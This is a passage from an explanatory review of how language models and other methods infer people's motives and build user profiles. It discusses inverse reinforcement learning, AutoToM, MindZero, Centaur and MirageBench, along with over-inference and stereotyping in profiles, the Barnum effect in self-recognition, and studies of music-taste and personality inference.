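Predictive accuracy may not reveal that a model is wrong about a person's motives. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that treats her as enjoying boring tasks predicts 99% of her days correctly. A model that includes her goal could predict all of them, but a few small errors about how she pursues it would make it less accurate than the model that is completely wrong about her motives.

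Better knowledge of how people decide would help. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, review attempts to predict human decisions. In one, a neural network trained on people's choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles predicted the choices better than any existing psychological theory. Researchers set the payoffs in such experiments, so they know the stakes of every choice. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) similarly proposes to learn the relationship between wishes and behaviour by recording people on tasks whose rewards the researchers know or can label. This avoids the theorem's limit by adding evidence. But the woman at midnight isn't doing a labelled task, so applying the method to her would require assuming that she behaves as people do in the labelled ones.

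An approximately correct account of how people decide may not be enough to infer what they want. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study the three most common accounts in the field, all of which treat people as rational or rational with some randomness. Each includes a discount rate, which sets how much less a reward matters if it comes later. They prove that if the assumed discount rate differs at all from the true one, the inferred reward function can be almost unrelated to the real one. The same is true of any error about how actions change the person's situation.

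The bonuses and charges that cancel out help to explain why. They cancel exactly at only one discount rate. If the bonuses are large enough, even a tiny error in that rate leaves a remainder that outweighs everything the person really cares about.

Misjudging one parameter, how random a person's choices are, is harmless because the inferred reward function still ranks her options correctly. But small errors in the record of her behaviour, such as those from watching her for only a few days, can produce large errors in the inferred reward.

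These worst cases depend on allowing reward functions that no human would have. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding some reward functions in advance might avoid the worst errors, as long as the true one is kept. A language model's knowledge of human motives could help identify which ones to exclude. This would remove strange explanations that fit the data by accident, but it could also remove the true explanation of the behaviour of someone with unusual motives.

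### AutoToM and MindZero

Some researchers have language models write down rival explanations and compare them, instead of asking directly for the answer. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a model lists a person's possible preferences and gives each a prior probability. It then estimates how likely someone with each preference would be to take each available action. Once the person acts, a posterior probability replaces each prior.

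*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates more of this process. It answers questions about what characters in stories and videos believe or want. A language model identifies what the character did, said and could see, and selects the relevant hidden states, such as a goal or a belief. It proposes a few possibilities for each state, discards the unlikely ones and estimates probabilities, such as how likely an action is given a goal and a belief. The program then combines these estimates using Bayes' rule. If the result is too uncertain, it adds another hidden state or includes earlier parts of the story.

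In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange them in a bouquet. AutoToM had to infer whether she believes that they are fresh. Its first attempt used only the state of the roses, what she saw and what she believed, and gave a probability of 0.50. Because this was too uncertain, the program added her goal and her action. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to start making it from roses that she knows are damaged. The action was already in the story, but the program could not use it as evidence until it included a hypothesis about her goal.

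Across five sets of test questions, AutoToM answered 80.9% correctly, while GPT-4o, the language model it used, answered 63.4% correctly on its own. The difference was largest on questions about people looking for things in a simulated home, where AutoToM scored 75.5% and GPT-4o 44.0%. Versions for which the researchers chose the hidden states did only slightly better overall, at 82.7%. But Zhang, Jin and colleagues report that the language model can give inaccurate likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar. This is a serious weakness for the midnight log, where the hypotheses lead to nearly the same behaviour and small errors in the likelihoods could decide the answer.

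Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested AutoToM with newer models in *MindZero*. On the questions about homes, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 67.2% to 80.2%. On questions about which two coloured blocks someone in a grid was trying to bring together, Gemini scored 68.0% on its own and 47.0% with AutoToM, where guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. This second comparison is not quite fair, because AutoToM received a written description of the grid, while Gemini on its own saw a picture.

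AutoToM is slow because it has to consult a language model many times for each question. MindZero instead trains a small model to produce several hypotheses with probabilities in one go. No one tells the model during training what the person really wanted. Its reward is

Σ *q*ᵢ log(*L*ᵢ × *P*ᵢ) − Σ *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

where *q*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives to hypothesis *i*, *L*ᵢ is the likelihood of the observed actions and *P*ᵢ is the prior. The first sum favours hypotheses that are plausible and explain the behaviour. The second favours spreading the probability over several hypotheses. For a given list, the reward is highest when the model's probabilities equal the posteriors that Bayes' rule would give.

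Training discourages confidence most when the evidence is weakest, as the example of the job adverts shows. After the midnight log alone, a model that was certain the woman wanted to leave would score 0.69 lower than one that reported probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. After the letter, the same certainty would lower its score by only 0.08.

MindZero still relies on assumptions about how people act to supply its likelihoods. In the grid, the likelihoods came from a program that plans routes to a goal. The simulated people also took the shortest route to their goals, apart from some random moves. The small model's score on the questions about blocks rose from 37.7% to 95.0% with training. In the simulated home, another language model estimated the likelihoods and priors, so any mistaken assumptions in its estimates could have passed into training.

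The more practical test was whether the trained model could help a simulated person finish a household task faster. A helper watched the person, inferred their goal and fetched things. The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Increase in speed |
|---|---|
| Small model before training | 2.3% |
| MindZero | 19.1% |
| Without a prior | 17.0% |
| With only one hypothesis | 10.3% |
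| Without the reward for spreading probability | 5.2% |

Keeping several hypotheses open mattered much more than the prior. This let the helper wait for the person to take a second plate before deciding how many places to lay. The prior mainly ruled out silly goals, such as putting an apple in the dishwasher, and stopped the model from listing every object in the kitchen to make any action fit.

Twelve students then did four of the tasks themselves in the simulated home. MindZero made them 19.7% faster and Gemini 3 Flash 23.4% faster, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small group. The untrained model made them 2.6% faster. The method therefore works with real people, at least when they are given a goal from a short list. Like the recordings of people booking flights for researchers, this experiment tests intent, not motive.

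User profiles could keep rival motives open in the same way. *Mind Modeling* (Gena, 2026) gives the example of a robot that looks after an elderly man who hesitates and does not mention his medication. The robot keeps three hypotheses instead of recording that he is bad at taking it. He may think he has already taken it, he may have forgotten, or he may be avoiding the subject. Gena has not yet tested the idea, but Chen and colleagues' model estimated shoppers' personalities better when it had to write competing interpretations.

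A list of hypotheses only helps if it includes the true one. The calculation about the resignation letter gave a probability of 0.92 that she wants to leave because it included only three motives. Suppose we add a fourth, helping her brother change jobs, with a prior of 0.1, and reduce the other priors in proportion. If 30% of people with this motive would draft the letter for him, the probability that she wants to leave falls to 0.76, and the probability that she is helping her brother is 0.17. A language model's wide knowledge of human motives makes it more likely to include this motive, but it would have to read the name at the bottom of the letter to find out whether the letter is his.

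## What do language models fill in when evidence is missing?

A model can write a confident account of who is resigning and why even if the resignation letter has no name on it. Anything in that account that goes beyond the woman's records comes from the model's training. Part of it is a general view of how people make decisions, and the rest is associations, such as the kind of flat a software engineer is likely to live in.

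### Do models expect people to be rational?

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, gave five models from 2024 two tasks from psychology experiments. In one, the models predicted which of two gambles people had chosen in 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people. For example, the options might be $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $12. The risky option has the higher expected value, or average payoff over many plays (0.5 × $12 = $6), but many people would take the $5.

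In the other task, the models inferred what people like from what they choose. Someone who takes a red sweet when she could have had a blue and a green one together shows a stronger liking for red than someone who was offered only the red one. The models compared 47 such choices in pairs, and the researchers used the results to rank the choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for one particular sweet. People had ranked the same choices in an earlier experiment. A second version of the task used electric shocks instead of sweets.

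The table gives the results for GPT-4o when it reasoned step by step before answering.

| What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| People's choices of gamble, and the gamble with the higher expected value | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's predictions, and the gamble with the higher expected value | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o's predictions, and people's choices | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o's ranking and people's ranking, sweets | 0.97 |
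| GPT-4o's ranking and people's ranking, shocks | 0.87 |

GPT-4o predicted that people would nearly always take the gamble with the higher expected value, which they do not. The pattern was similar when it was asked what share of people would choose each gamble, so it was not just naming the most popular option. More reasoning mainly strengthened the assumption that people maximize expected value. When GPT-4 Turbo reasoned step by step instead of answering at once, the correlation between its predictions and expected value rose from 0.41 to 0.93, while the correlation with people's actual choices rose only from 0.60 to 0.64. When asked what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave answers that were less rational and closer to what the people had done.

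On the second task, GPT-4o agreed closely with people because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally, regardless of how they themselves choose. This makes the error hard to notice, since a reader who checks a model's explanation of someone's behaviour against her own intuition may be relying on the same mistaken assumption.

A model that applied this assumption to the midnight log would mistake delay for indifference, as Steinhardt and Evans's first program did with Alice. But the model might not apply it there, because language models are trained on a lot of writing about procrastination, and a story about a tired woman at midnight is more likely to evoke that writing than a list of payoffs and probabilities is. Liu, Geng and colleagues acknowledge that results from such abstract tasks may not carry over to real life.

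They suggest that the assumption comes from the training text. Editing removes mistakes and bad arguments from books, articles and blog posts, so the people in them may seem more consistent than real people are. The assumption may also arise because people often misreport why they act. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason, and almost all denied that it had mattered. A model trained on explanations like theirs would learn the reasons people give, which can differ from what actually moved them. The two tasks provide no direct experimental support for either explanation.

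### Newer models

Later studies have used other tasks, and their results are more mixed. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) had five models play a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50 and the best choice about 33. A player who expects the others to work this out should choose 22, and further rounds of the same reasoning lead towards 0. Students in the original experiment chose 36.7 on average. The researchers told the models they were playing undergraduates, and the models' average choices ranged from 2.8 (Llama 4 Maverick) to 22.2 (GPT-4o mini).

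Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models tend to see their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. But a model can play lower than the students did without overestimating them. The winning number against those students would have been about 24, so the two GPT models, at about 22, judged them well, while Llama's number was much too low. In the four 18-player games for which the paper gives a human average, 11 of the 20 model averages were below the number that would have won and 9 were above it. The models also adjusted to what the prompt told them about their opponents. When the target was half the average, Claude Sonnet 4 chose 5.4 on average against people described as scoring high on a test of careful thinking, and 21.0 against people described as scoring low.

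Other studies have examined the choices models make themselves. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that in standard economic games, models share money more fairly and cooperate more often than people do, and that these differences have persisted across model generations and prompt styles. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models trained to reason at length choose more rationally than other models. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report that larger and more advanced models answer questions about preferences more like people do, but often answer questions about beliefs rationally. A model's own choices need not match the choices it expects people to make, although in the gambling study GPT-4o's choices and predictions were about equally rational.

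Even when models choose as people do, they may not do so for the same reasons. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.4, choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. When the prompt presented the purchase as a treat or an upgrade, the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version as when the purchase was routine. People shift in the same direction, and a leading theory is that a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. The researchers could test this explanation on ten of the models, and only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt showed both changes. A model that used its own choices as a guide to a shopper's could therefore predict the purchase correctly and still give the wrong reason for it. However, this test compared the models with a theory of human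 choice, not with people who answered the same questions.

### Centaur

If models are wrong about people because they learn from writing, training them on records of what people did should help. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a participant's next choice from the experiment's instructions and the participant's choices so far.

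Centaur assigned an average probability of 64% (geometric mean) to the choices made by participants whose data had been held back. The original Llama assigned 56%, and models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments assigned 57%. Centaur beat those specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices better than Llama in experiments that were not in its training data, including a familiar task with a new story about magic carpets and a set of logic problems of a new type.

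Centaur predicts people's choices without explaining them, but the researchers used it to improve an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Given the data, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated the explanation that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. This rule fit the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but much less well than Centaur did. In all the choices that Centaur got right and the rule got wrong, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A rule that weighed the number of ratings against the experts' reliability matched Centaur's accuracy.

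DeepSeek-R1's first explanation was plausible but partly wrong. The researchers could correct it because they had data on many people's choices between products with known ratings. Nobody has such a dataset for the woman on the job site. The experiments also included almost no information about the participants, so Centaur could not learn how age or personality affects people's choices.

Some critics doubt that Centaur understands the experiments at all. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, retested it on the four tasks where it had done best. It still beat the specialised models on all four when they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to choose the letter J every time. But the remaining text still described each trial and its payoff, so the model may have worked out the task from that. When they left only the letters that participants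 had pressed, Centaur beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks. It must have been using patterns in the sequence, such as a tendency to repeat the last answer. Such habits are part of how people behave, but they don't reveal what people are trying to achieve. Centaur did significantly better with the original text than in any of these tests, so it was using some of the meaning. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more broadly that Centaur offers no theory of mental processes and would probably fit any sufficiently regular data, whether or not a mind had produced it.

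### Three facts about a stranger

While the studies so far concern what models assume about people in general, *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measures what models assume about a particular person. The researchers define over-inference as stating something about a user that the available evidence does not support. Their test, MirageBench, uses 150 invented people with 15 attributes each, such as their job, hobbies and living situation. Twelve models received only three facts about each person. One of the invented people, Alex Chen, works as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat called Pixel who knocked over a cup of coffee.

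For each person, the models wrote a dating profile and a letter of recommendation, planned a weekend in an unfamiliar city, chose a $100 birthday present, described the person's home, and said what stressed the person most. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, then acted as judge. It divided the answers into 143,616 claims about the users and sorted them into four categories:

- Grounded claims restate one of the facts, such as that Alex enjoys rock climbing.
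- Reasonable claims go one common-sense step further. For example, someone who was still watching anime at 4 a.m. might be a night owl.
- Stereotype claims rely on what a group is supposed to be like, such as that a software engineer's flat has a modern, functional design.
- Fabricated claims have no basis in the facts, such as that Alex wants to meet someone who shares a passion for adventure.

Claims that are fabricated or based on stereotypes count as over-inference. On average, they made up 41.6% of claims, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, a small model. The share depended more on the task than on the model.

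| Task | Over-inference | Fabricated | Stereotype | Reasonable | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday present | 27.0% | 18.3% | 8.8% | 32.9% | 40.0% |
| Dating profile | 28.5% | 24.0% | 4.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| Weekend itinerary | 38.7% | 28.5% | 10.2% | 35.3% | 26.0% |
| Main source of stress | 39.8% | 30.7% | 9.1% | 38.2% | 22.0% |
| Letter of recommendation | 48.2% | 40.4% | 7.8% | 39.8% | 12.0% |
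| Describe the home | 57.8% | 38.0% | 19.8% | 27.2% | 15.0% |

A model can use the facts to choose a present for Alex, such as a chalk bag for climbing, but none of them is about Alex's home. The question about stress is the closest to a question about motive, because the model has to infer what troubles Alex from only three remarks. Two-fifths of the claims in those answers lacked adequate support.

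Several features of the test raise these figures. The prompt included instructions to be "specific and personalized" and to write a convincing letter of recommendation. Nobody can do that without making things up if they know only the person's job title and that the person has a cat. A user who asks a model to describe what it thinks her home looks like is also asking for a guess, and would probably take the answer as one. A guess could still be classed as a stereotype if it was hedged, since one of the paper's examples of a stereotype is a sentence about what an engineer's apartment "probably" looks like.

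The judge also had to ignore what the request itself revealed. When a user asked for a weekend itinerary, the claim that she was planning a weekend trip counted as fabricated. Sun, Zhang and Sheng defend this rule because a system has no privileged access to a user's intentions, but they accept that it makes the rate an upper limit for some tasks. The rule seems too strict, because a request is some of the best evidence of what a person wants.

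A guess counts as over-inference even if it happens to be true. This is right for a test of whether models stay within their evidence, but 41.6% is therefore not the share of claims that were false. The judge compared the claims with each person's full list of attributes, but the paper doesn't report how many were correct in the six tasks.

Relying on a single judge seems to be a smaller problem. A person sorted 400 of the claims without knowing the judge's decisions, and agreed with the judge 95% of the time about whether a claim was over-inference. When they disagreed, the person was usually stricter. If the same corrections applied to all the claims, the average over-inference rate would rise to about 45%. The line between stereotype and fabrication is less clear. One claim was that a user who has a rare parrot, knits and improvises on the piano also sits in coffee houses. The judge called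 this a stereotype, and the person called it a fabrication. The finding that models invent three times as often as they stereotype therefore depends partly on which associations the judge recognised.

### Stereotypes

The researchers divided their 150 people into three groups of 50. The first group fitted common expectations, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga. The second defied them, such as Derek Park, a kindergarten teacher who knits and can deadlift 500 pounds. The third did neither. Over-inference was 44.8% for the first group and 37.0% for the second, and all 12 models over-inferred more for the first group.

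The models saw only three facts about each person and none of the person's other attributes, so the difference most likely comes from those facts, not from greater care with unusual people. Knitting and a 500-pound deadlift give a model plenty to write about and don't fit a familiar type that it could use to fill in the rest. The results for the neutral group support this reading. Its rate was 43.9%, nearly the same as for the stereotypical people, so the people with surprising facts are the exception. A distinctive detail in an interaction history may reduce how much a model invents about a user, but an unusual user whose records look ordinary would benefit less.

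Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) show more directly in *The Personality Trap* that such details can come from the model. They gave several older models the answers to 24 yes-or-no personality questions and asked each to describe a person who would answer that way, including the person's gender, race, religion, politics and sexual orientation. GPT-3.5 described a woman 91% of the time and GPT-4o 26% of the time, and the answers cannot justify both figures because both models received the same 826 sets. GPT-4o also made 99% of the people white and 85% of them agnostic.

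The researchers then changed the answers to give everyone the highest possible score for psychoticism, which in this questionnaire means a tough-minded and unconventional temperament, not mental illness. The share of non-binary people in GPT-4o's descriptions rose from 29% to 89%, and the share with progressive politics rose from 35% to 98%. GPT-3.5 still described hardly anyone as non-binary. The questionnaire answers were simulated, and the prompt asked for every attribute, so the models almost had to guess. But commercial profiling systems also ask for attributes such as life stage and occupation, and models may guess these too when evidence is missing, unless the prompt allows "Unknown", as Alibaba's does.

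Language models may keep making stereotyped inferences about users even when the users have said who they are. Sun, Zhang and Sheng cite studies by Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) and by Kantharuban and colleagues (2025), among others, as evidence of this. For example, if the invented bread-maker told an assistant that he was a childless man with a nephew, the assistant might still suggest lunchbox recipes for busy mothers.

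Filling a gap with what is common can be reasonable. It follows from Bayes' rule when there is no other evidence, and it improved Chen and colleagues' estimates of shoppers' personalities. But Bayes' rule gives a probability. If 60% of people who buy a child's raincoat are mothers, the purchase alone supports only a 0.6 probability that the buyer is a mother. A profile that states "She is the mother of a five-year-old" leaves the probability out, and any system that reads the profile next will treat the statement as a fact.

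### Can models catch their own inventions?

A system could ask the model to check its answer before storing anything. In MirageBench, each model reviewed its own answers and sorted its claims into the same four categories. Qwen3-8B's self-review gave an over-inference rate of 13.0%, while the judge's rate was 48.7%. The self-reviewed rate was higher than the judge's for Kimi K2.5 (58.2% against 43.1%) and GPT-5.5 (46.4% against 38.5%).

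Across the 12 models, those that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it according to the judge (a rank correlation of −0.60). Sun, Zhang and Sheng call this a "Self-Monitoring Inversion", though they describe it as exploratory because the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06. The correlation weakens to −0.33 without Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, which had the two lowest self-reported rates. The models and the judge also extracted claims separately, with GPT-5.5 finding about 34 in each of its answers and the judge about 12. It's therefore safer to conclude that self-reported rates are no guide to how models compare than that they rank models in reverse.

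Self-checks were more useful for comparing answers from the same model. If we take one answer from the half in which the judge found more over-inference and one from the half in which it found less, the model's self-check gave the first answer a higher rate of over-inference 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. Chance would give 50%. Developers could use self-checks to decide which answers to review. Qwen3-8B's self-checks were the least informative, and those of the stronger models were mostly near the top of the range.

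### What happens when guesses enter memory

An invented detail in a dating profile does little harm if the user deletes it, but it matters more if the system saves it and uses it to interpret her later actions, as could happen with the bread-maker's wish for healthier food. Sun, Zhang and Sheng ran a small pilot to see how inferences build up. The models started with three facts about a person, read eight more messages one at a time, and updated a stored profile after each.

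By the eighth round, GPT-5.5 had stored an average of 125 inferred attributes and Claude Opus 4.6 about 105. GPT-5.4 nano had stored 15, about as many as after the first round. The models that accumulated the most attributes rarely deleted any. From one round to the next, GPT-5.5 dropped 0.4% of its stored attributes, while Qwen3-8B dropped 70% and GPT-5.4 nano 82%, largely rewriting their profiles each time.

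The pilot covered only two people, and its prompt told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. The number of attributes was therefore almost certain to grow for any model that followed the instructions, and the models that looked worst may have been the ones that followed them most closely. Each message also contained new evidence, so some of the 125 attributes were probably well founded. The pilot counted inferences but did not check how many were supported by evidence.

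The researchers never saw a model withdraw an inference because of a later message. For example, GPT-5.5 kept the inference "urban professional lifestyle" for a person who later described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun". The later message suggests the inference was wrong but doesn't clearly contradict it, since someone who often travels to cities for work could say the same. A better test would have included messages that clearly ruled out an earlier inference and a prompt that allowed the models to delete it.

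### Asking for evidence

The same models did far better when the researchers asked them directly what they could infer. In this part of the test, each model listed every claim it could reasonably make from the three facts, marked each one as stated or inferred, and explained its reasoning. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of these claims incorrect, depending on the model.

This figure may not measure the same thing as the 41.6%. The paper doesn't define "incorrect". If it means that a claim conflicts with the person's true attributes, unsupported claims that were right by chance or couldn't be checked would not have counted. The request for reasonable inferences also encouraged models to stick to safe ones, whereas the six tasks rewarded detail. Even so, a difference in scoring is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap. Models can often separate supported claims about a user from guesses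 when a prompt asks for evidence, but they state both confidently when it asks for a finished letter or a vivid description.

Much of the problem therefore lies in how developers request and label the output. Sun, Zhang and Sheng recommend that systems label each stored statement as said by the user, inferred from evidence the model can point to, or generated without evidence. They did not test this, but Cohen and colleagues applied a similar idea when they gave speculation a separate field. An accurate confidence score could be more informative than a label, but the scores from General User Models were barely more informative than giving every statement the same score.

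Labels would also make some errors easier to repair. If an assistant has stored "afraid of losing her job" with a note that it inferred this from forty adverts, it can drop the statement when it learns that the adverts were for her brother. Without the note, it could not trace the statement to the adverts. But the label does not improve the inference itself. A model that assumes people act rationally, or that nurses do yoga, can cite real evidence for a conclusion that follows only if the assumption is true.

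## Does it show that a profile is accurate when people recognise themselves in it?

If a model wrongly assumes that a nurse does yoga, she can correct it. Asking people whether their profiles are right is therefore an obvious test, and it produced both the accuracy scores for General User Models and the depth ratings for behavior latticing. But people also recognise themselves in descriptions that weren't written about them.

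### Forer's classroom experiment

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Forer describes a trick he played on his introductory psychology class. His 39 students filled in a questionnaire about their interests, hopes and ambitions. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were identical and contained 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from a newsstand astrology book. One was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself". Another described the reader as disciplined on the outside but worried and insecure inside.

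Before they learned of the trick, the students rated, from 0 to 5, how well the sketch revealed the basic characteristics of their personality. Sixteen gave it a 5, eighteen a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, for an average of 4.3. They also marked each statement as true, false or uncertain, and on average accepted 10.2 of the 13.

Psychologists later named this the Barnum effect, after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, whose shows aimed to have something for everyone. In a review of later experiments, *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (1985), Dickson and Kelly point out that people accept many of these statements because they are accurate. Most people are self-critical at times, as 38 of Forer's 39 students said they were, so the statement does little to distinguish one person from another.

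Suppose a woman is 97% likely to agree with a statement if the system that wrote it has learned something about her. If 97% of people would also agree with it about themselves, her agreement does not change the odds that the system has learned anything about her. If only 10% would, her agreement multiplies those odds by almost ten.

Forer also found that people judge a whole description less carefully than its parts. One student accepted only five of the statements and still gave the questionnaire 4 out of 5. Across the class, the number of statements a student accepted was not significantly related to their rating of the questionnaire. Accepting a few statements seems to have been enough for students to trust the whole. This is a reason to have people judge statements one at a time, as the participants did for General User Models.

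In most of the studies that Dickson and Kelly review, people rated the same general description as more accurate when they believed it was written for them personally. They preferred favourable descriptions to unfavourable ones. In one experiment, people who thought their description came from an inkblot test found it deeper than did people who thought it came from a questionnaire.

But people can often tell true statements about themselves from false ones when the statements are specific. In another experiment, students rated a Barnum description as more accurate than the results of a real personality test, but also as less specific to them. When the researchers asked directly, the students recognised that the description would also suit their classmates.

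### Why accounts of motives invite the effect

A language model can write Barnum statements without anyone intending it to. Most people sometimes want approval, put off hard decisions or worry about falling behind, so a profile that mentions these motives will usually be partly right. Details from the interaction history then make the profile look personal. A model might write that the invented bread-maker "bakes on Saturdays to regain the sense of control that her working week takes away". The log shows that she bakes on Saturdays, but the need for control would fit almost anyone with a job and a hobby. A reader who sees that the first half is correct may be more inclined to believe the second.

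Several of Forer's statements join opposites, such as being sociable at some times and reserved at others, so a reader can find memories that confirm them either way. Behavior latticing prompts the model to look for contradictions. The resulting insights start from observations of one person, but they can easily end up joining opposites in the same way.

Flattery also makes a profile seem more accurate. For *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), Lee had 238 people answer questionnaires and play an investment game, then showed them predictions about how they would invest in future. The predictions supposedly came from AI, astrology or personality psychology, but Lee had made them all up. A randomly chosen half of the participants received positive predictions and the rest received negative ones. Those who received positive predictions rated them as more valid, personalised,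 reliable and useful. Training a model on users' approval of their profiles would therefore probably make the profiles more flattering, whether or not it made them more accurate.

Chatbot fortune-telling shows that people can find such text convincing even when the method cannot work. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Divination by Prompt*, collected more than 23,000 posts and comments about fortune-telling with the language model DeepSeek from the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu. About 43% expressed belief in the results, 18% expressed disbelief, and the rest were neutral or unclear. The researchers attribute the belief largely to the Barnum effect and to people's tendency to remember the predictions that seemed right. The sample also includes only people who chose to post or comment, and those with startling results had more reason to do so.

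One interviewee called the readings "incredibly accurate". Her boyfriend often asked DeepSeek whether he had committed a traffic offence that day, and it sometimes replied that the police might have seen him but were too lazy to write a ticket. If no ticket came, the couple could count the reply as correct whether or not any police officer had been there. A profile that says someone is "secretly" afraid of losing her job is similarly hard to refute, because even calm behaviour fits it.

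*Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026) found that 36% of posts expressed scepticism, often by asking whether the model was just saying nice things. Some of the users whom Li and colleagues studied repeated the same prompt in a new conversation, or tried another model, and lost faith when the answers differed. This is a sensible way to catch random answers, but a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

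### The Deezer study

A better test is to mix in profiles of other people. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) did this with 64 employees of the music streaming service Deezer. Each employee read 17 profiles in random order, 12 describing their own listening and 5 describing other users', and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched their musical taste.

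The twelve profiles came from three language models (Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), each of which wrote about the last 30, 90, 180 and 365 days. For each period, a program found the person's 15 most played artists and a favourite track by each, and gave the model details such as genre, country and play count. The researchers then subtracted each person's median rating of the strangers' profiles from their rating of each of their own profiles. This removes the credit a person would give any profile, for example because it praises their "diverse" taste.

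People rated their own profiles higher than strangers' profiles, so the profiles contained real information about the listener, and the Barnum effect cannot explain all of the recognition. However, the researchers chose the strangers at random, so a metal fan could reject a stranger's profile just because it mentioned reggaeton. The result therefore supports the profiles' broad claims about genre more than their finer interpretations. Comparing people with strangers who had similar tastes would have been a harder test. Liu, Qiu and colleagues made a similar comparison when they tested headline writing, by swapping in matched records.

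The choice of model affected the ratings (*p* = 0.006), and Llama's profiles received the highest. All three models had the same lists of tracks, so the difference must come from what they selected and how they phrased it. Llama often named artists and tracks, although the prompt discouraged this, and some participants liked it. Ratings of this kind can reward a model for copying, because a listener will readily recognise herself in a profile that names her favourite singer, even though the name only repeats her listening history.

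The length of the period made no significant difference (*p* = 0.19), even though people's top tracks over 30 days often differed from their top tracks over a year. A month of listening may be enough to describe someone's main tastes. A single score from 1 to 7 may also have been too coarse to reflect what a shorter period left out. One participant, who usually listened to a lot of reggae, noticed that it was missing altogether.

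The researchers also used the profiles to recommend music. A program compared each profile with descriptions of 10 tracks that the person had played and 1,000 that they had not, and ranked the tracks by similarity. Profiles that people rated higher led to slightly better rankings for Gemini and Llama, but not for DeepSeek. Whether people recognise themselves in a profile is therefore a poor guide to how well it predicts what they will play, and vice versa. For example, "Occasional soul and rock influences" may describe someone fairly, but it barely narrows down what she will play next.

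Participants gave lower ratings to profiles based on more rap tracks and higher ratings to those based on more metal. This held for all three models, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's usual genres, age and breadth of taste. It suggests that a profiling system may serve some listeners worse than others. Sguerra and colleagues could not tell whether the models or the genre labels in the music database caused the difference, and 64 employees of one company are a small sample for such comparisons. People with narrow tastes also rated their own profiles above a stranger's by a wider margin. Their tastes may be easier to summarise, but they may also have been quicker to reject a stranger's profile.

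Most of the profiles' content concerned taste, which is easier to recognise than a motive. In one exception, Gemini wrote that a listener whose top tracks included "Dog Music (Sleeping Music)" seemed to use music for relaxation or as background, though the track may have been played to calm a dog. The listener gave that profile 7, and gave the DeepSeek and Llama profiles based on the same tracks 4 each. The remark about relaxation may explain the higher rating, but the listener rated the whole paragraph, most of which was about electronic and Latin music, so the rating doesn't show whether the remark was accurate.

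### Comparing profiles with personality questionnaires

Personality is one area where researchers can compare a model's conclusions with something other than the person's opinion of those conclusions. Psychologists commonly describe people by the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). Standard questionnaires measure each trait by asking about many specific habits and feelings. A correlation of 1 between the model's scores and the questionnaire's would mean that they rise and fall exactly in line, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

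For *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), Peters, Cerf and Matz had 566 Americans each exchange 15 messages with a chatbot based on GPT-4 and then complete a 60-item questionnaire. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions. GPT-4 estimated the participants' personality traits from the transcripts alone.

| What the chatbot had to do | Mean correlation | Range across traits and groups |
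|---|---|---|
| Collect evidence about the five traits without revealing it | 0.44 | 0.25 to 0.64 |
| Get to know the user | 0.22 | 0.07 to 0.37 |
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.21 |

A correlation of 0.44 means the estimates account for about 19% of the differences between people's questionnaire scores, and 0.12 means they account for just over 1%. The assistant's conversations most resemble an ordinary interaction history, because the user chose the topics and the chatbot did not ask personal questions. The same model did much worse when the conversation contained less relevant evidence.

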